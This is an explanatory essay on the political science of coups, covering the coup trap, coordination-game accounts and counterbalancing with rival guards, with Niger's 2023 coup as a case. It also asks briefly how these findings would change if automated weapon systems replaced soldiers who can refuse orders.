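# The coup trap and coup-proofing when soldiers are replaced by machines

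## What are a coup, a coup trap and coup-proofing?

A coup d'état is an illegal attempt by soldiers, or by other people inside the state, to remove the person who governs it. Research on coups has two main findings. The first is that countries that have had a coup tend to have more, which political scientists call the coup trap. The second is that rulers who fear a coup arrange their armed forces so that officers cannot easily remove them. This is called coup-proofing, and it often leaves those forces worse at fighting. Researchers reached both findings by studying human armies, whose soldiers can disobey orders, change sides or plot. Weapons that work without a soldier at each trigger would replace many of those soldiers, and it is not obvious how far the findings would still apply.

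### Niger, July 2023

The coup in Niger in July 2023 took little more than a day, and press reports show what the plotters needed from other soldiers at each step.

The coup against President Mohamed Bazoum began in the presidential guard, the unit whose job was to protect him. General Abdourahamane Tchiani had commanded the guard for twelve years, according to allAfrica's *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches*. While a plot is still secret, its leaders need a few willing participants and the silence of everyone else who notices something. Because of this secrecy, they cannot canvass the rest of the army, so they start without knowing how much support they have. *How Mechanization Shapes Coups* (Choulis, Mehrl and colleagues, 2022) takes this point from earlier work by Erica De Bruin.

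On Wednesday 26 July the guards detained Bazoum in his offices in the capital, Niamey. They needed no one else for this first move, because they already stood between the president and everyone who might have helped him. Late that day a spokesman, Colonel Major Amadou Abdramane, announced on state television that the officers had suspended the constitution, closed the borders and imposed a curfew. The coup reportedly lacked the backing of the entire military at first, according to UN News' *Niger* (2023). But Connor Davis, writing for the defence publisher Janes, noted that the men around Abdramane wore various Nigerien uniforms, so a garrison commander watching at home could easily have concluded that the whole army was involved.

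The response of the other units decided the outcome. On Thursday the army command declared its support, saying it wanted to avoid "a deadly confrontation between the different forces", as quoted in The African's *Niger army backs coup to prevent bloodbath* (2023). Walsh and Peltier's *Niger's president vows to save democracy as army says it backs coup* described the president that same day as defiant and still held by his guards. Davis found no reports of fighting between the guard and the army. After that the plotters needed only garrisons, police and ministries to keep obeying whoever gave the orders, and they did. Tchiani was still in power three years later.

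### Which events count as a coup

Most recent research uses the definition and data from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, which defines a coup attempt as an illegal and overt attempt by soldiers or other members of the state elite to unseat the sitting chief executive. When Nepalese police rose against their officers over bad food rations, that was a mutiny, because nobody challenged the prime minister. The fall of Idi Amin in Uganda in 1979 was an invasion, because the Tanzanian army overthrew him. Plots and rumours do not count either, partly because governments invent them to justify repression. A coup attempt does not have to involve bloodshed, and civilians can lead one, as Senegal's prime minister, Mamadou Dia, did unsuccessfully in 1962. However, *Coup leaders* (Eschenauer-Engler and Herre, 2026) found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020.

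Powell and Thyne count a coup attempt as successful if the perpetrators seize power and hold it for at least seven days. The Soviet plotters of 1991 therefore failed, because they deposed Mikhail Gorbachev for only three days. Powell and Thyne admit that the seven-day threshold is somewhat arbitrary, but they prefer it to asking whether the plotters got the government they wanted, since nobody can reliably establish what that was.

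To build the dataset, they merged fourteen earlier lists, which gave 2,141 candidate events, and searched press archives for the doubtful ones. They dropped more than 800 candidates, either because the sources had no record of them or because they turned out to be rebel offensives, street protests or plots that never became visible. The final list held 457 attempts in 94 countries between 1950 and 2010, of which 227 (49.7%) succeeded. Africa had 169 of the attempts, the Americas 145 and Europe 12. Attempts were most frequent in the mid-1960s and have become rarer since.

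The dataset's total has grown to more than 490 successful and failed coups since 1950, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Coups and Other Irregular Leadership Changes* (2026), a handbook for American officials published in July. *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a dissertation that uses these data, counts 245 successes up to 2024, so the success rate remains close to half. The current figure is provisional. On the dataset's page, Powell has tentatively added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and announced substantial revisions for the weeks after it.

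Other researchers count differently. The Cline Center's *Coup d'État Project*, at the University of Illinois, lists 472 realized coups and 408 failed attempts between 1945 and early 2026, a success rate of about 54%. It also lists 281 conspiracies, which Powell and Thyne would leave out. *Coup Agency and Prospects for Democracy* (Albrecht, Koehler and Schutz, 2021) compares several datasets, including four that cover 1950 to 2017. Those four list between 409 and 530 attempts, with success rates between 40% and 51%. The paper's own total of 477 is almost the same as Powell and Thyne's 475 for those years, but it drops 34 of their events and adds 37 others. It also counts a coup as successful only if the plotters hold power for ten days. "About half" is a fair summary, but the exact percentage depends a good deal on coding decisions.

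Officers who expect to fail mostly don't try, and plots that collapse before anyone sees them never enter the data, so a success rate of one half doesn't mean that any officer who tries has an even chance. Attempts are also rare. In the data that Choulis and colleagues assembled for 1979 to 2019, only 155 of 6,153 country-years, about 2.5%, had one.

Powell and Thyne also removed 52 events in which the chief executive himself seized power. Khaled el-Azm, for instance, became premier of Syria in 1962 by a legal vote, then dissolved parliament and ruled by decree. Such an event is a self-coup, an illegal seizure of extra power by the executive already in office. Writers on AI and political power often count self-coups as coups, understandably, because a head of government with perfectly obedient machines is one of the cases that worries them most. But coup plotters must get units to abandon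 their commander-in-chief, or at least to stand aside, whereas a ruler who stages a self-coup is already at the top of the chain of command and needs those units to keep obeying after his orders become illegal. Powell and Thyne's figures cover only coups, so they can't be used to estimate how often self-coups happen or succeed.

### Battle, election or coordination game

In *Seizing Power* (2014), Naunihal Singh described three ways to explain why some coups succeed and others fail. One is to see a coup as a battle. The side with more men and better weapons in the right places wins, so a ruler should worry most about who commands the armour near the capital. Another is to see it as an election in which only officers vote. Each backs the side he prefers because of his pay, his prospects, the state of his equipment or how the government is running a war, so a ruler stays safe by keeping officers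 content.

Singh favours a third account, in which a coup is a coordination game, meaning that each person's best choice depends on what he expects the others to choose. Officers on both sides fear a civil war inside the army, and nobody wants to end up on the losing side. An officer will therefore do what he thinks the others will do, even if that means joining a coup he dislikes or staying out of one he likes.

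A little algebra shows how strong this effect can be. (It is a simplification of the argument and not Singh's own model.) Suppose an officer must pick a side before he knows what the others will do, and let p be his estimate of the chance that the rest of the army goes over to the plotters, in which case they win. If he joins and they win, he gains W. If he joins and they lose, he loses L, perhaps his life. If he stays loyal and they win, he loses M; if he stays loyal and they fail, nothing changes for him. Joining is the better bet when

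p > L / (L + M + W).

With L = 6, M = 3 and W = 1, the threshold is 0.6. This officer gains very little from the coup, but he will still join if he thinks it more than 60% likely that the others will. If all his colleagues reason the same way, there are two stable outcomes: everybody joins or nobody does. An officer who thinks of the coup as an election looks mainly at W, the gain from a change of government, whereas the plotters Singh describes try to raise p, the officer's estimate of how likely the others are to join.

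They do so by what Singh calls "making a fact", which a review of the book in Australian Outlook describes as bluffing senior officers into believing that most of the army has already joined them. This explains why plotters so reliably head for the television station, which has little value in a firefight, and why soldiers appeared on television in Niger in a mix of uniforms.

Singh supports the argument with several kinds of evidence, as The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power* recounts. In wider data, Albrecht and colleagues found that coups led from the top of the military hierarchy succeed much more often than coups from the middle and lower ranks. This fits Singh's argument well, because a general can telephone other commanders and speak in the army's name, which makes his claim to have won easier to believe. But generals also tend to command more troops, so the finding fits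 the view of coups as battles too and can't be used to decide between the two explanations.

Niger has now had an example of each. The army command's statement of July 2023 reads almost like a textbook description of a coordination game, though a general who has just changed sides has every reason to present the change as prudence, and he may have known of the plot beforehand. The events of 29 August 2026 looked far more like a battle. Soldiers attacked the area around the presidential palace, the airport and other sites in Niamey, and the presidential guard retook the air base with Russian help, according to a diplomatic source quoted in *Gunshots, Explosions Rock Presidential Palace, Airport in Failed Coup* (Ehigiator, 2026). By most accounts the rebels were young soldiers from the front against jihadist groups who lacked the rank to speak for the army. They failed despite whatever sympathy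 they had in other units. Analysts quoted in Legit.ng's *Recent Nigerien Coup Attempt* disagreed over whether it was a coup attempt.

### The guardianship dilemma

A government needs an armed force to protect it from foreign enemies and rebels, but a force strong enough to do that is also strong enough to overthrow the government. Political scientists call this the guardianship dilemma, and several, including Besley and Robinson, have modeled it formally. Choulis and colleagues point out that a ruler can buy an army's goodwill with new equipment, but the army cannot make a binding promise to stay loyal once it has the equipment.

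Coup-proofing is any measure a ruler takes to make people less likely to attempt a coup, or less likely to succeed if they do. He may keep separate armed forces that can resist the regular army, which scholars call counterbalancing. He may also promote officers more for their ties to him, often through kinship, ethnicity or party, than for their skill. The military governments of the Sahel, the dry belt south of the Sahara, offer current examples. *The Palace Guard Against the Trenches* describes Niger as a country with two armies: a presidential guard that gets the best equipment and the safest postings, and regular units that lose men along the borders. In Mali, the government arrested two generals and more than fifty other military personnel after a reported plot in August 2025.

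These measures shift the dilemma rather than resolve it. The guard that was supposed to keep Bazoum in office removed him, and three years later it saved its former commander.

Niger also illustrates the coup trap. It had coup attempts in 2010, 2021 and 2023 before the violence of 2026. Mali had two coups in two years, and Burkina Faso's current ruler overthrew a man who had also come to power in a coup. Each coup may make the next one easier, which statisticians call state dependence, or the same poverty, war and grievances may produce all of them. The dates alone are not enough to distinguish between these explanations.

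### Remote control and automation

Russian troops deployed drones against the rebels in Niamey, according to allAfrica's *Au pays*. A remotely piloted weapon still has a soldier operating it, so this was not a case of machines replacing soldiers. Distance may well make the operator readier to obey, since he runs less risk and never meets the people he is aiming at, and a foreign operator has fewer ties to the local army than a native one. But he can still decline to fire, stall, warn the other side or join the plot.

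An automated force, by contrast, consists of armed machines that carry out orders without a soldier at each weapon who could refuse. If one person orders the machines to hold a bridge against all comers, they hold it. The force still depends on some people. Some hold the control credentials, which are the passwords, keys and legal authorities that let a person command the force, update it or switch it off. Others write the software, repair the machines and supply the parts. These people can also refuse or conspire, but there may be dozens of them where an army has tens of thousands, and they are not stationed in garrisons all over the country. Many real systems will fall in between, with one operator supervising fifty machines, for example. A rough test for any system is to count the people whose refusal would stop an order.

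This argument rests on definitions, and the history of coups can test it only indirectly because the armies involved were made up of people. In the coup of July 2023, the guards had to be willing to lock up the man they protected, and the army command gave way, if its statement is to be believed, because it did not want soldiers to kill other soldiers. Machines have no such reluctance, and an automated force has no garrison commanders who watch television to find out which side is winning. But a ruler with an automated force would still depend on a force that someone else might learn to command. The question is which findings about coups depend on people who can refuse, defect or conspire.

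## Does one coup make the next more likely?

Niger's repeated coups may reflect state dependence, meaning that each coup raises the risk of another, or only the country's lasting poverty and war. If coups cause coups, foiling one also prevents some later ones, and a government grows safer with each year it survives. If poverty and war explain the risk, a decade without a coup doesn't reduce it, but does suggest that it was lower all along than people had feared.

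### How countries can look trapped when they are not

Suppose that half of all countries have a 10% risk of a coup every year and the other half have a 1% risk. In this invented world the risks never change, and no coup has any effect on any other. An observer who doesn't know which countries are the risky ones sees a coup somewhere. The chance that this country belongs to the risky half is now

0.10 / (0.10 + 0.01) = 0.909,

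so the chance of another coup there next year is 0.909 × 10% + 0.091 × 1%, or 9.2%. For a country that had no coup this year, the chance of belonging to the risky half is 0.90 / (0.90 + 0.99) = 0.476, and next year's risk is 5.3%. A coup this year therefore predicts a risk nearly three-quarters higher next year, although nobody in this world ever staged a coup because of an earlier one. The coup only revealed what kind of country it was.

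Real differences between regions are about this large. Belkin and Schofer's *Toward a Structural Understanding of Coup Risk* (2003) counted coups and failed attempts from 1960 to 2000 and found about 0.12 per country per year in South America, 0.09 in Africa and 0.01 in Europe.

The same arithmetic makes coup risk appear to fall over time. The table shows the risk an observer should expect in the coming year, given the number of years since a country's last coup. The upper row uses the risks above, and the lower row raises the risk for the risky half.

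| Constant yearly risk in the two halves | Straight after a coup | After 9 quiet years | After 18 quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% and 1% | 9.2% | 8.3% | 6.8% |
| 30% and 1% | 29.1% | 17.5% | 2.6% |

If some countries face a 30% risk of another coup each year and others face a 1% risk, the expected risk falls by 85% between the ninth quiet year and the eighteenth, even though no country has become safer. By the eighteenth year, most of the high-risk countries have had another coup, so nearly all the countries still without one are low-risk.

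Temporary crises can also make it look as if one coup led to the next. A lost war or a collapse in export prices may raise the risk for two or three years and bring on several coups, none of which caused the others. *Coup Traps* (Collier and Hoeffler 2005), a draft paper on Africa, records five attempted coups in Togo in 1991 alone, and three plots, a failed attempt and a successful coup in Burkina Faso in 1983. A constant yearly risk would almost never produce such clusters, so the risk in those countries must have risen for a while. Either the first attempt or the crisis surrounding it could have raised it.

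The usual way to account for lasting differences between countries is to compare each country only with itself, using country fixed effects. This doesn't remove the effect of temporary crises, and it introduces a bias. If a country had four coups in forty years, scattered at random, the 39 years other than a given coup year contain three coups, a rate of 7.7%, while the 39 years other than a given quiet year contain four, a rate of 10.3%. The comparison therefore makes coups seem to prevent later coups even when they have no effect. The bias shrinks as the record gets longer, but because it works against finding a trap, more coups following earlier ones within the same country would be stronger evidence of a trap than the raw number suggests.

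### What the studies found

Londregan and Poole (1990), in *Poverty, the Coup Trap, and the Seizure of Executive Power*, studied 121 countries between 1950 and 1982. Poverty and coups may each cause the other, so a country that is merely poor could look caught in a coup trap. Londregan and Poole therefore modelled income and coups together, letting each affect the other. Poor countries had many more coups, and a past coup made further ones more likely even after the model allowed for the two-way link with income.

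Adjusting for income deals with what is probably the most important source of a false trap. The Globalist cites an unnamed "classic study" which found that each doubling of income per head cuts the chance of a successful coup by 40% to 70%, depending on the region. An effect that large would by itself make coups cluster in the same countries, even if one coup did not make the next more likely. But two equally poor countries can differ for decades in other ways, such as how their colonial rulers recruited the army, and adjusting for income doesn't account for those differences.

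Collier and Hoeffler used Patrick McGowan's records of events in Africa, collected from published sources, which included 145 plots that went no further, 109 failed attempts and 82 successful coups. Since every attempt starts with a plot, they counted all 336 events as plots, and they had complete data for 254 of them. Several events often fell in the same year, so they split each year into five 73-day periods and estimated the chance of a plot in each. The average country had a 2.17% chance per period, or about 10.4% a year.

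Collier and Hoeffler found that doubling the time since the last plot cut the risk of another by 62.7%. This figure is for plots, not coups. Doubling income per head cut the risk by only 14.3%, and raising the growth rate by four percentage points cut it by 7.5%. When they reran the analysis on whole years, using three standard methods, the time since the last plot was the only variable that stayed clearly significant in all three.

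Records of foiled plots may be unreliable because their only source is the government that foiled them. A recently frightened ruler may discover or invent more plots, which alone would make plots cluster. But the time since the last event also predicted actual attempts and successful coups, which are much harder to invent.

Lasting differences between countries are a more serious problem for this result. Collier and Hoeffler deny that a "fixed effect" makes some countries so prone to coups, and argue that these countries never get out of the dangerous period after a plot. They don't test this claim, because their models include no country effects. The average time since the last plot in their data was nearly nine years, so doubling it means going from about nine years without a plot to about eighteen. In the invented world, the same doubling cuts the expected risk by 18% with the milder set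 of risks and by 85% with the harsher one. The 62.7% cut in the real data lies between the two. Collier and Hoeffler did control for income, growth and ethnic make-up, which removes some of the lasting differences, but quite possibly not all.

Belkin and Schofer approached the problem by separating structural risk from triggers. Structural risk comes from features of a country that change slowly, such as weak civic organisations. A trigger is a short crisis that decides when a coup happens, for instance an officer's sudden grievance. They compare structural risk to high cholesterol and a trigger to the jog that brings on the heart attack. Their index of structural risk has three parts:

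- the strength of civil society, which they estimate from memberships in international non-governmental organisations;
- the legitimacy of the regime, which they estimate from how open and how settled political competition is;
- whether a successful coup took place in the past ten years.

One index of coup risk scores 167 states for each year from 1960 to 2000. The quarter of cases with the lowest scores had one coup or attempt for every 195 years of government, compared with one for every seven years in the quarter with the highest scores. This gap slightly overstates how well the index predicts coups from other conditions, because its scores are partly based on recent coups.

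In a model with income and region, Belkin and Schofer found that each coup in the previous ten years multiplied the odds of a new one by about 1.8. When they added domestic unrest, wars and whether soldiers governed the country, the multiplier fell to about 1.3. Unrest may explain some of that fall, if it caused both the earlier coups and the later ones. But military government is often the result of a coup, and in the same model military regimes had more than six times the odds of a coup that civilian regimes had. If a coup brings soldiers to power and other soldiers then find them easier to overthrow, the first coup has made another more likely. The lower multiplier leaves out this effect because the model holds the type of regime constant. The true multiplier may well lie between 1.3 and 1.8.

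Their models also go further than Collier and Hoeffler's by using random effects, which give each country its own constant level of risk. But random effects assume that this level is unrelated to the other variables in the model. That is hard to believe, since a country with a high underlying risk will nearly always have more coups in its recent past. Some of the estimated effect of past coups is therefore probably due to the country's underlying risk.

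Researchers can also underestimate how much one coup raises the risk of another, because they observe only the attempts that rulers' precautions failed to prevent. Syria's last successful coup was in 1970 and France's in 1958, but when Belkin and Schofer wrote, specialists would have agreed that Syria was at much greater risk of a coup. Its rulers had kept their officers from acting through patronage, rival forces and ethnic favouritism. If a ruler who comes to power in a coup takes such precautions, the coup may have raised the underlying risk even though the number of later attempts stays low.

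Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán (2014), in *Breaking Out of the Coup Trap*, used a longer record, covering 18 Latin American countries across the twentieth century, and again found that recent coups raised a president's risk of being overthrown. Restricting the comparison to one region removes some lasting differences between countries, such as those between Bolivia and Belgium. Unlike Londregan and Poole, they found no link between coups and the level of development, and they found none with growth or inequality either. One possible reason is that incomes vary less within Latin America than across the world, which makes an effect of development harder to detect.

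*The Coup Trap in Latin America* (Lehoucq 2026) extends this work to more than 320 coups in the same number of countries between 1900 and 2014. Slightly fewer than half removed the president, and Lehoucq's statistical model correctly predicts 80% of those successful coups. He also used interviews, memoirs and newspapers to check whether the politics behind them matched his theory. Half of the coups the model missed came in the first decades of the century, and the others grew out of extreme conflicts between the elected branches of government. Predicting such rare events this well is impressive, but it doesn't prove state dependence, since a model that only sorted dangerous countries from safe ones could also predict well.

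The most recent estimate comes from *Can We Predict Which Countries Are Most at Risk of a Coup?*, a study by students at the London School of Economics that covers 150 countries from 1980 to 2024. It associates a coup in the past five years with a predicted risk about ten percentage points higher. This increase can't be compared directly with Choulis and colleagues' finding that 2.5% of country-years had an attempt, because the two numbers are on different scales. The students describe a predicted probability of about 0.3 for Haiti in 2024 as relatively low, which it couldn't be if it were an ordinary yearly frequency. Their strongest predictor by far was the military's influence in government, another feature that can be both a lasting trait of a country and a result of its last coup.

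Coups cluster in countries that have recently had them, and this finding is about as well established as any in the field. One coup probably does raise the risk of another (true state dependence), because the association holds after controlling for income and appears in samples as different as Africa and Latin America. It is much less certain how much of the clustering this effect explains, so neither 62.7% nor ten percentage points is a reliable estimate of the risk that one coup adds.

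### How one coup could cause another

Collier and Hoeffler emphasize the legitimacy that is lost in a coup. Soldiers usually stay loyal partly because they think disloyalty would be wrong, and a government can encourage this by recruiting and promoting people who already think so. A ruler who has just taken power by force can't call his own coup legitimate without admitting that the next one might be too. He also lacks the acceptance that comes from having been in office for a long time.

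They treat the existence of a coup trap as a test of this idea, but the test is weak because every other mechanism also predicts a trap. They also found that more democratic African countries had no lower risk of plots. They concluded that if legitimacy protects a government, officers must base their sense of it on something other than elections.

A coup can also change what officers expect of each other. This mechanism follows most directly from Singh's account of coups as coordination games. In the earlier example, an officer joined if he thought it more than 60% likely that the rest of the army would. After watching one president fall in an afternoon, he will find it easier to believe that the army would go along again. The punishment he expects for failure may change too. If the last plotters who failed were only exiled, his expected loss might fall from 6 to 3, which would lower his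 threshold from 60% to about 43%. Either change could make him more willing to join a coup even if he dislikes the new government no more than the old one.

The best evidence for this comes from presidents who survived. Lehoucq examined cases in which his model predicted a coup that never happened, and found what he calls an "atmosphere of crisis," in which people widely expected that the president would not last. Plotters exploited that expectation when they could. The cases are good evidence of how officers and politicians talked, but weaker evidence of cause and effect, since memoirs written after a coup tend to make it sound inevitable, and a president may attract such talk because he really is weak.

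Other coups come from factions that survived the last one. The winners control the palace, but units that stayed out, or lost, still have their weapons and commanders, and they may fear a purge. Belkin and Schofer cite Samuel Finer, a scholar of military politics, for the view that this largely explains why a counter-coup so often follows a coup. The explanation fits the events in Burkina Faso in 1983 well. The danger from rival units should be greatest in the first months, then fall as the winners dismiss their opponents or come to terms with them. Legitimacy, by contrast, takes years to build, and officers may remember a successful coup for a generation. Measuring how the risk changes month by month after a coup could therefore help to separate these explanations.

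Ethnic recruitment can make the risk of coups last longer. When a ruler fills the officer corps with his own group, officers from other groups have a reason to stage a coup before he finishes. If he succeeds, the officers he leaves behind have a reason to overthrow any successor from a different group, even an elected one, because he may replace them with members of his own. Kristen Harkness, a political scientist who studies African armies, has used this argument to explain why coups recur in Africa.

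Collier and Hoeffler's data offer only slight support for a link with ethnicity. Countries where one group made up between 45% and 90% of the population had a somewhat higher risk of plots than others, but the difference was not clear for actual attempts. Their measure also describes the whole population rather than the army, and they suspect that African armies recruited selectively. If so, the ethnic makeup of the population is a poor guide to who held the commands.

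Of the possible mechanisms, economic damage can be checked most directly. If coups make countries poorer and poverty causes coups, one coup could lead to another. Londregan and Poole found little sign that coups slowed later growth, but Grier, Grier and Moncrieff found a substantial loss of income in *Uncertain Times* (2025). According to PoliSciData's *Coups Cut GDP 10–12% Within Five Years*, they compared income changes in countries with and without a successful coup, adjusting for differences between the two groups. Five years after a coup, income per head was 10% to 12% lower than it would otherwise have been, and the gap had not begun to close. Lower investment, weaker rule of law and more repression explained most of the loss.

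Even a loss of that size can't explain much of the coup trap. On a logarithmic scale, an 11% fall in income is about a sixth of a halving. If doubling income cuts the risk of a plot by 14.3%, as Collier and Hoeffler estimate, the fall should raise that risk by only 2% or 3% of its previous level, and the slower growth might add another 4%. The Globalist cites much steeper effects, which would put the rise between 8% and 25%. These calculations are rough because they combine estimates from different samples, but all the increases are small compared with the differences in risk between countries that had a recent coup and countries that did not.

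The loop may be weakest where coups are most common. Jong-A-Pin and Yu (2014), in *Leadership Change and Economic Growth in Politically Unstable Countries*, compared successful coups with failed ones because both happen in countries unstable enough for someone to attempt a coup. Replacing the leader raised growth in the least developed countries and lowered it in other developing countries. This doesn't contradict Grier and her colleagues, because a comparison with failed coups leaves out any damage from the attempt itself.

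The same design would be a good way to study the coup trap, because it would show whether successful coups lead to more later attempts than failed ones do. It would not measure any effect that successful and failed coups share, such as the example they set for other officers.

These mechanisms also depend on soldiers to different degrees, so replacing soldiers with machines will affect some more than others. A faction needs units that obey it, but a government can lose its legitimacy or revenue whatever kind of army it has.

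### How countries have left the trap

Lehoucq counts about half a dozen Latin American countries that escaped chronic instability. In Chile, Colombia, Costa Rica and Uruguay, civilian coalitions negotiated a way out through elections. In Mexico and Nicaragua, rulers built dictatorships that lasted.

The main evidence for elections comes from Lehoucq and Pérez-Liñán, who found that establishing open political competition ended the cycle of coups. In systems without it, a president's risk of being overthrown started high and declined over time, while in competitive systems the risk was much lower on average and stayed roughly level. This is probably because politicians who can hope to win the next election have less to gain from asking the army for help, and officers who act without civilian allies find it harder to govern.

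Competition may simply survive where officers have already lost interest in politics, which would make it a result of the escape rather than a cause. Lehoucq's cases are some evidence against this, because the civilian coalitions he describes came under attack while they were still negotiating their agreements. The escape is also not always permanent. Chile is on his list, but its armed forces overthrew Salvador Allende in 1973.

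In Africa, however, Collier and Hoeffler found that a country's democracy score had no effect on its risk of coup plots, and they concluded that economic growth would do more to protect African governments than further political reform. But the average African country in their data scored about −4 on a scale from −10 to 10, so the data included few openly competitive systems. A small step away from harsh dictatorship may not reduce the risk, even if full competition does. The LSE students' results are consistent with this. More than 90% of the coups in their data took place under non-democratic governments, and the most vulnerable were those between dictatorship and democracy, which held elections but rigged them. Such governments get little legitimacy from the vote, and they lack the surveillance and patronage that protect a full dictatorship.

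Mexico and Nicaragua took the opposite route. Their rulers purged the security forces of rivals, then bought off or exiled the civilians who might have encouraged a plot. This removed the factions left over from earlier coups and taught the remaining officers not to expect support from one another. Such purges are dangerous, since officers who see one coming have a strong reason to stage a coup first. The list includes only countries that escaped the trap, so it leaves out any rulers who tried the same thing and lost power.

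## How do rival forces and presidential guards protect a ruler?

A ruler who thinks a purge too risky can leave his officers in place and build a second armed force to block a coup, a strategy called counterbalancing. Presidential guards, militarized police and party militias can all serve this purpose, but only under certain conditions. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who has tested whether counterbalancing works, named two in a 2020 interview with Hamilton College. The force must take its orders from outside the army's chain of command, and it must be able to reach the places that plotters try to seize.

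### What a rival force needs

*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) explains that a coup works when a small group seizes power quickly and the rest of the state quickly accepts it. A rival force therefore only has to fight the disloyal units that reach the palace and the ministries, and have some chance of beating them. It doesn't have to beat the army in a civil war. While it holds out, every other commander can see that the plotters haven't won yet.

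A rival force needs a separate chain of command because a general who is plotting could otherwise order it back to barracks. It also needs a base near the capital, since a loyal division two days' drive away would arrive too late to stop a coup. And it needs the same kinds of weapons as the army. Iraq's Popular Army, a party militia, grew to perhaps 650,000 men during the war with Iran in the 1980s, but it was mostly lightly armed infantry with poor training, and it often collapsed when the Iranians attacked. Regular officers would hardly have seen it as an obstacle. Quinlivan adds that the rival force's soldiers must believe they can face the army, because they won't start a fight they expect to lose.

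Separate recruitment is the hardest condition to meet, and Quinlivan uses arithmetic to show why. The Alawites, the religious minority from which Syria's ruling family came, made up about 12% of the population. Men aged 20 to 39 were about 11.4% of Syrians, so if every Alawite man of that age had joined the security forces, they would have numbered 13.7 per 1,000 inhabitants. The United States has a little over 2 police officers per 1,000, and a government facing serious internal conflict may need 20. A minority of that size can only just police a country if nearly all its young men take part.

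The small community that a ruler trusts to guard him can't also supply an army large enough to fight the neighbours. A single division needs roughly 10,000 lower-ranking soldiers, and with Iraq's age structure, a community of 70,000 would have to send every man between 20 and 39 to fill it. So the ruler still needs a large army that he doesn't fully trust, and a smaller, trusted force between that army and himself.

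### Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and half of them succeeded. By Quinlivan's count, Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Yet when he wrote, Hafez al-Asad had ruled Syria for nearly 29 years and Saddam Hussein had been president of Iraq for 20. The table gives the ground forces Quinlivan listed for 1998.

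| Country | Regular army | Main forces outside it |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | 9 brigades | National Guard, 8 brigades |
| Iraq | 18 divisions | Republican Guard, 6 divisions; Special Republican Guard, 4 brigades; Special Forces, 2 brigades |
| Syria | 9 divisions | Republican Guard, 1 division; Special Forces, 1 division |

The Saudi National Guard is older than the Saudi army. It grew out of the tribal fighters with whom Ibn Saud, the founder of the kingdom, conquered Arabia, and it still recruited from the tribes that stood by him during a revolt in 1929. The regular army drew heavily on the Hejaz, a region he had conquered. In the 1970s the government moved the army to new military cities near the borders and placed the Guard's main garrisons between those cities and Riyadh, so a rebellious armoured brigade would have had to get past the Guard to reach the capital. The air force often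 trained on restricted fuel, which kept its aircraft from flying far.

Iraq's Republican Guard became less exclusive when Saddam Hussein needed it to fight a war. At the start of the war with Iran in 1980, the Guard was one oversized brigade, filled with members of the ruling Baath Party and increasingly with men from Saddam Hussein's home town, Tikrit. He sent it to help take Khorramshahr but ordered one unit back to protect the regime. By 1986 the Guard had seven brigades. After a crisis meeting in March 1987 it expanded to 28, and its recruiters began to look for competence, transferring good officers from the army and drafting college students. These men fought well, but the Guard was now far too large to be made up of relatives and neighbours. After the Gulf War of 1991, Saddam Hussein formed the Special Republican Guard, whose duties included protecting him from the ordinary Republican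 Guard.

In Syria the danger came from the president's brother, Rifaat al-Asad, who commanded the Defence Companies. President Hafez al-Asad had created this force to guard airfields and government buildings around Damascus. By 1982 it had four brigades and received the best tanks before the army did. When Hafez fell ill in late 1983, he came to suspect that Rifaat meant to succeed him. He brought in the Special Forces and parts of an armoured division to support the Republican Guard, and they deployed in Damascus on 26 February 1984. Rifaat sent his own brigades into the city in force on 30 March.

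Neither side could win quickly, so both waited. During the standoff, the sheikhs of one Alawite group reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. The brothers then met, and Rifaat accepted Hafez's authority. Two months later the president flew him to Moscow with a group of other senior officers, and he ended up in exile in Geneva. The Defence Companies shrank to an ordinary division with standard pay. The president survived because he had several such forces, under commanders who did not want to serve Rifaat.

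Quinlivan chose these regimes because they had survived, and he treats their survival as proof that coup-proofing worked. Studying only survivors can't show how many other rulers built rival forces and fell anyway. All three governments also had oil money or other funds to spend on loyalty, and overlapping security agencies to watch the officers, so we can't tell from their survival how much the rival forces contributed.

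### Obstacles to coordination, or reasons to resist

A rival force could defeat a coup by making it harder for plotters to organize. Officers in a unified army meet all the time without arousing suspicion, whereas the commanders of separate forces rarely do. Powell (2014) gave this explanation in *Regime Vulnerability and the Diversionary Threat of Force*, arguing that counterbalancing creates coordination problems inside the military, which also make it worse at fighting wars. Quinlivan thought good training made the effect stronger, because a skilled officer works out how many units he needs to overcome the guard, and each extra unit means more people who must know about the plot.

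Suppose each commander the plotters approach has a 5% chance of giving them away. If they have to approach five commanders, the plot stays secret 77% of the time (0.95⁵). If the guard forces them to approach fifteen, it stays secret only 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵).

Or the rival force could contain people who have good reason to fight back. Plotters can promise the guard that it will keep its pay and privileges after the coup, but they can't make that promise binding. A guard with ties to the old ruler might help him return, so the new one has a strong motive to disband it. In the earlier example, with L = 6, M = 3 and W = 1, an army officer joined if he thought it more than 60% likely that the rest of the army would. For a guardsman whose unit the plotters would disband, W, the gain from joining a successful coup, becomes a loss. If that loss is 2, his threshold rises to

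6 / (6 + 3 − 2) = 0.86.

If he would lose 3, as much as he'd lose by resisting, the threshold reaches 1, and he won't join however confident he is that the plotters will win. Obstacles to coordination instead lower each officer's estimate of the chance that the others will join, without changing the threshold.

If rival forces protect a ruler mainly by obstructing planning, there should be fewer coup attempts, because more plots will collapse or be discovered before the coup begins. If they mainly supply people who resist, there may be just as many attempts, but soldiers should fight for the government in more of them.

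### Fewer successes, but no fewer attempts

De Bruin's *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018) tested both explanations with new data on security forces across many countries and sixteen case studies. Coup attempts were less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalanced the army with rival forces. She attributed this mainly to soldiers having reasons to resist a coup, and much less to plotters having trouble coordinating. But counterbalancing was not associated with fewer attempts, and creating a new security force raised the odds of an attempt in the following year.

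Her book, *How to Prevent Coups d'État* (2020), develops this work. The data cover 110 countries over fifty years, and she compiled them from more than 2,200 government documents, memoirs, news stories and other sources, as she explained in *6+1 Questions* (2021). She recorded who supervised each force, who served in it, what weapons it had and where it was based, so she could identify the forces able to confront the army. Unlike Quinlivan, she included rulers who counterbalanced and fell. Of the sixteen attempts she examined closely, twelve failed and four succeeded, according to The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*. In those cases, the threat of resistance mattered far more often than coordination problems.

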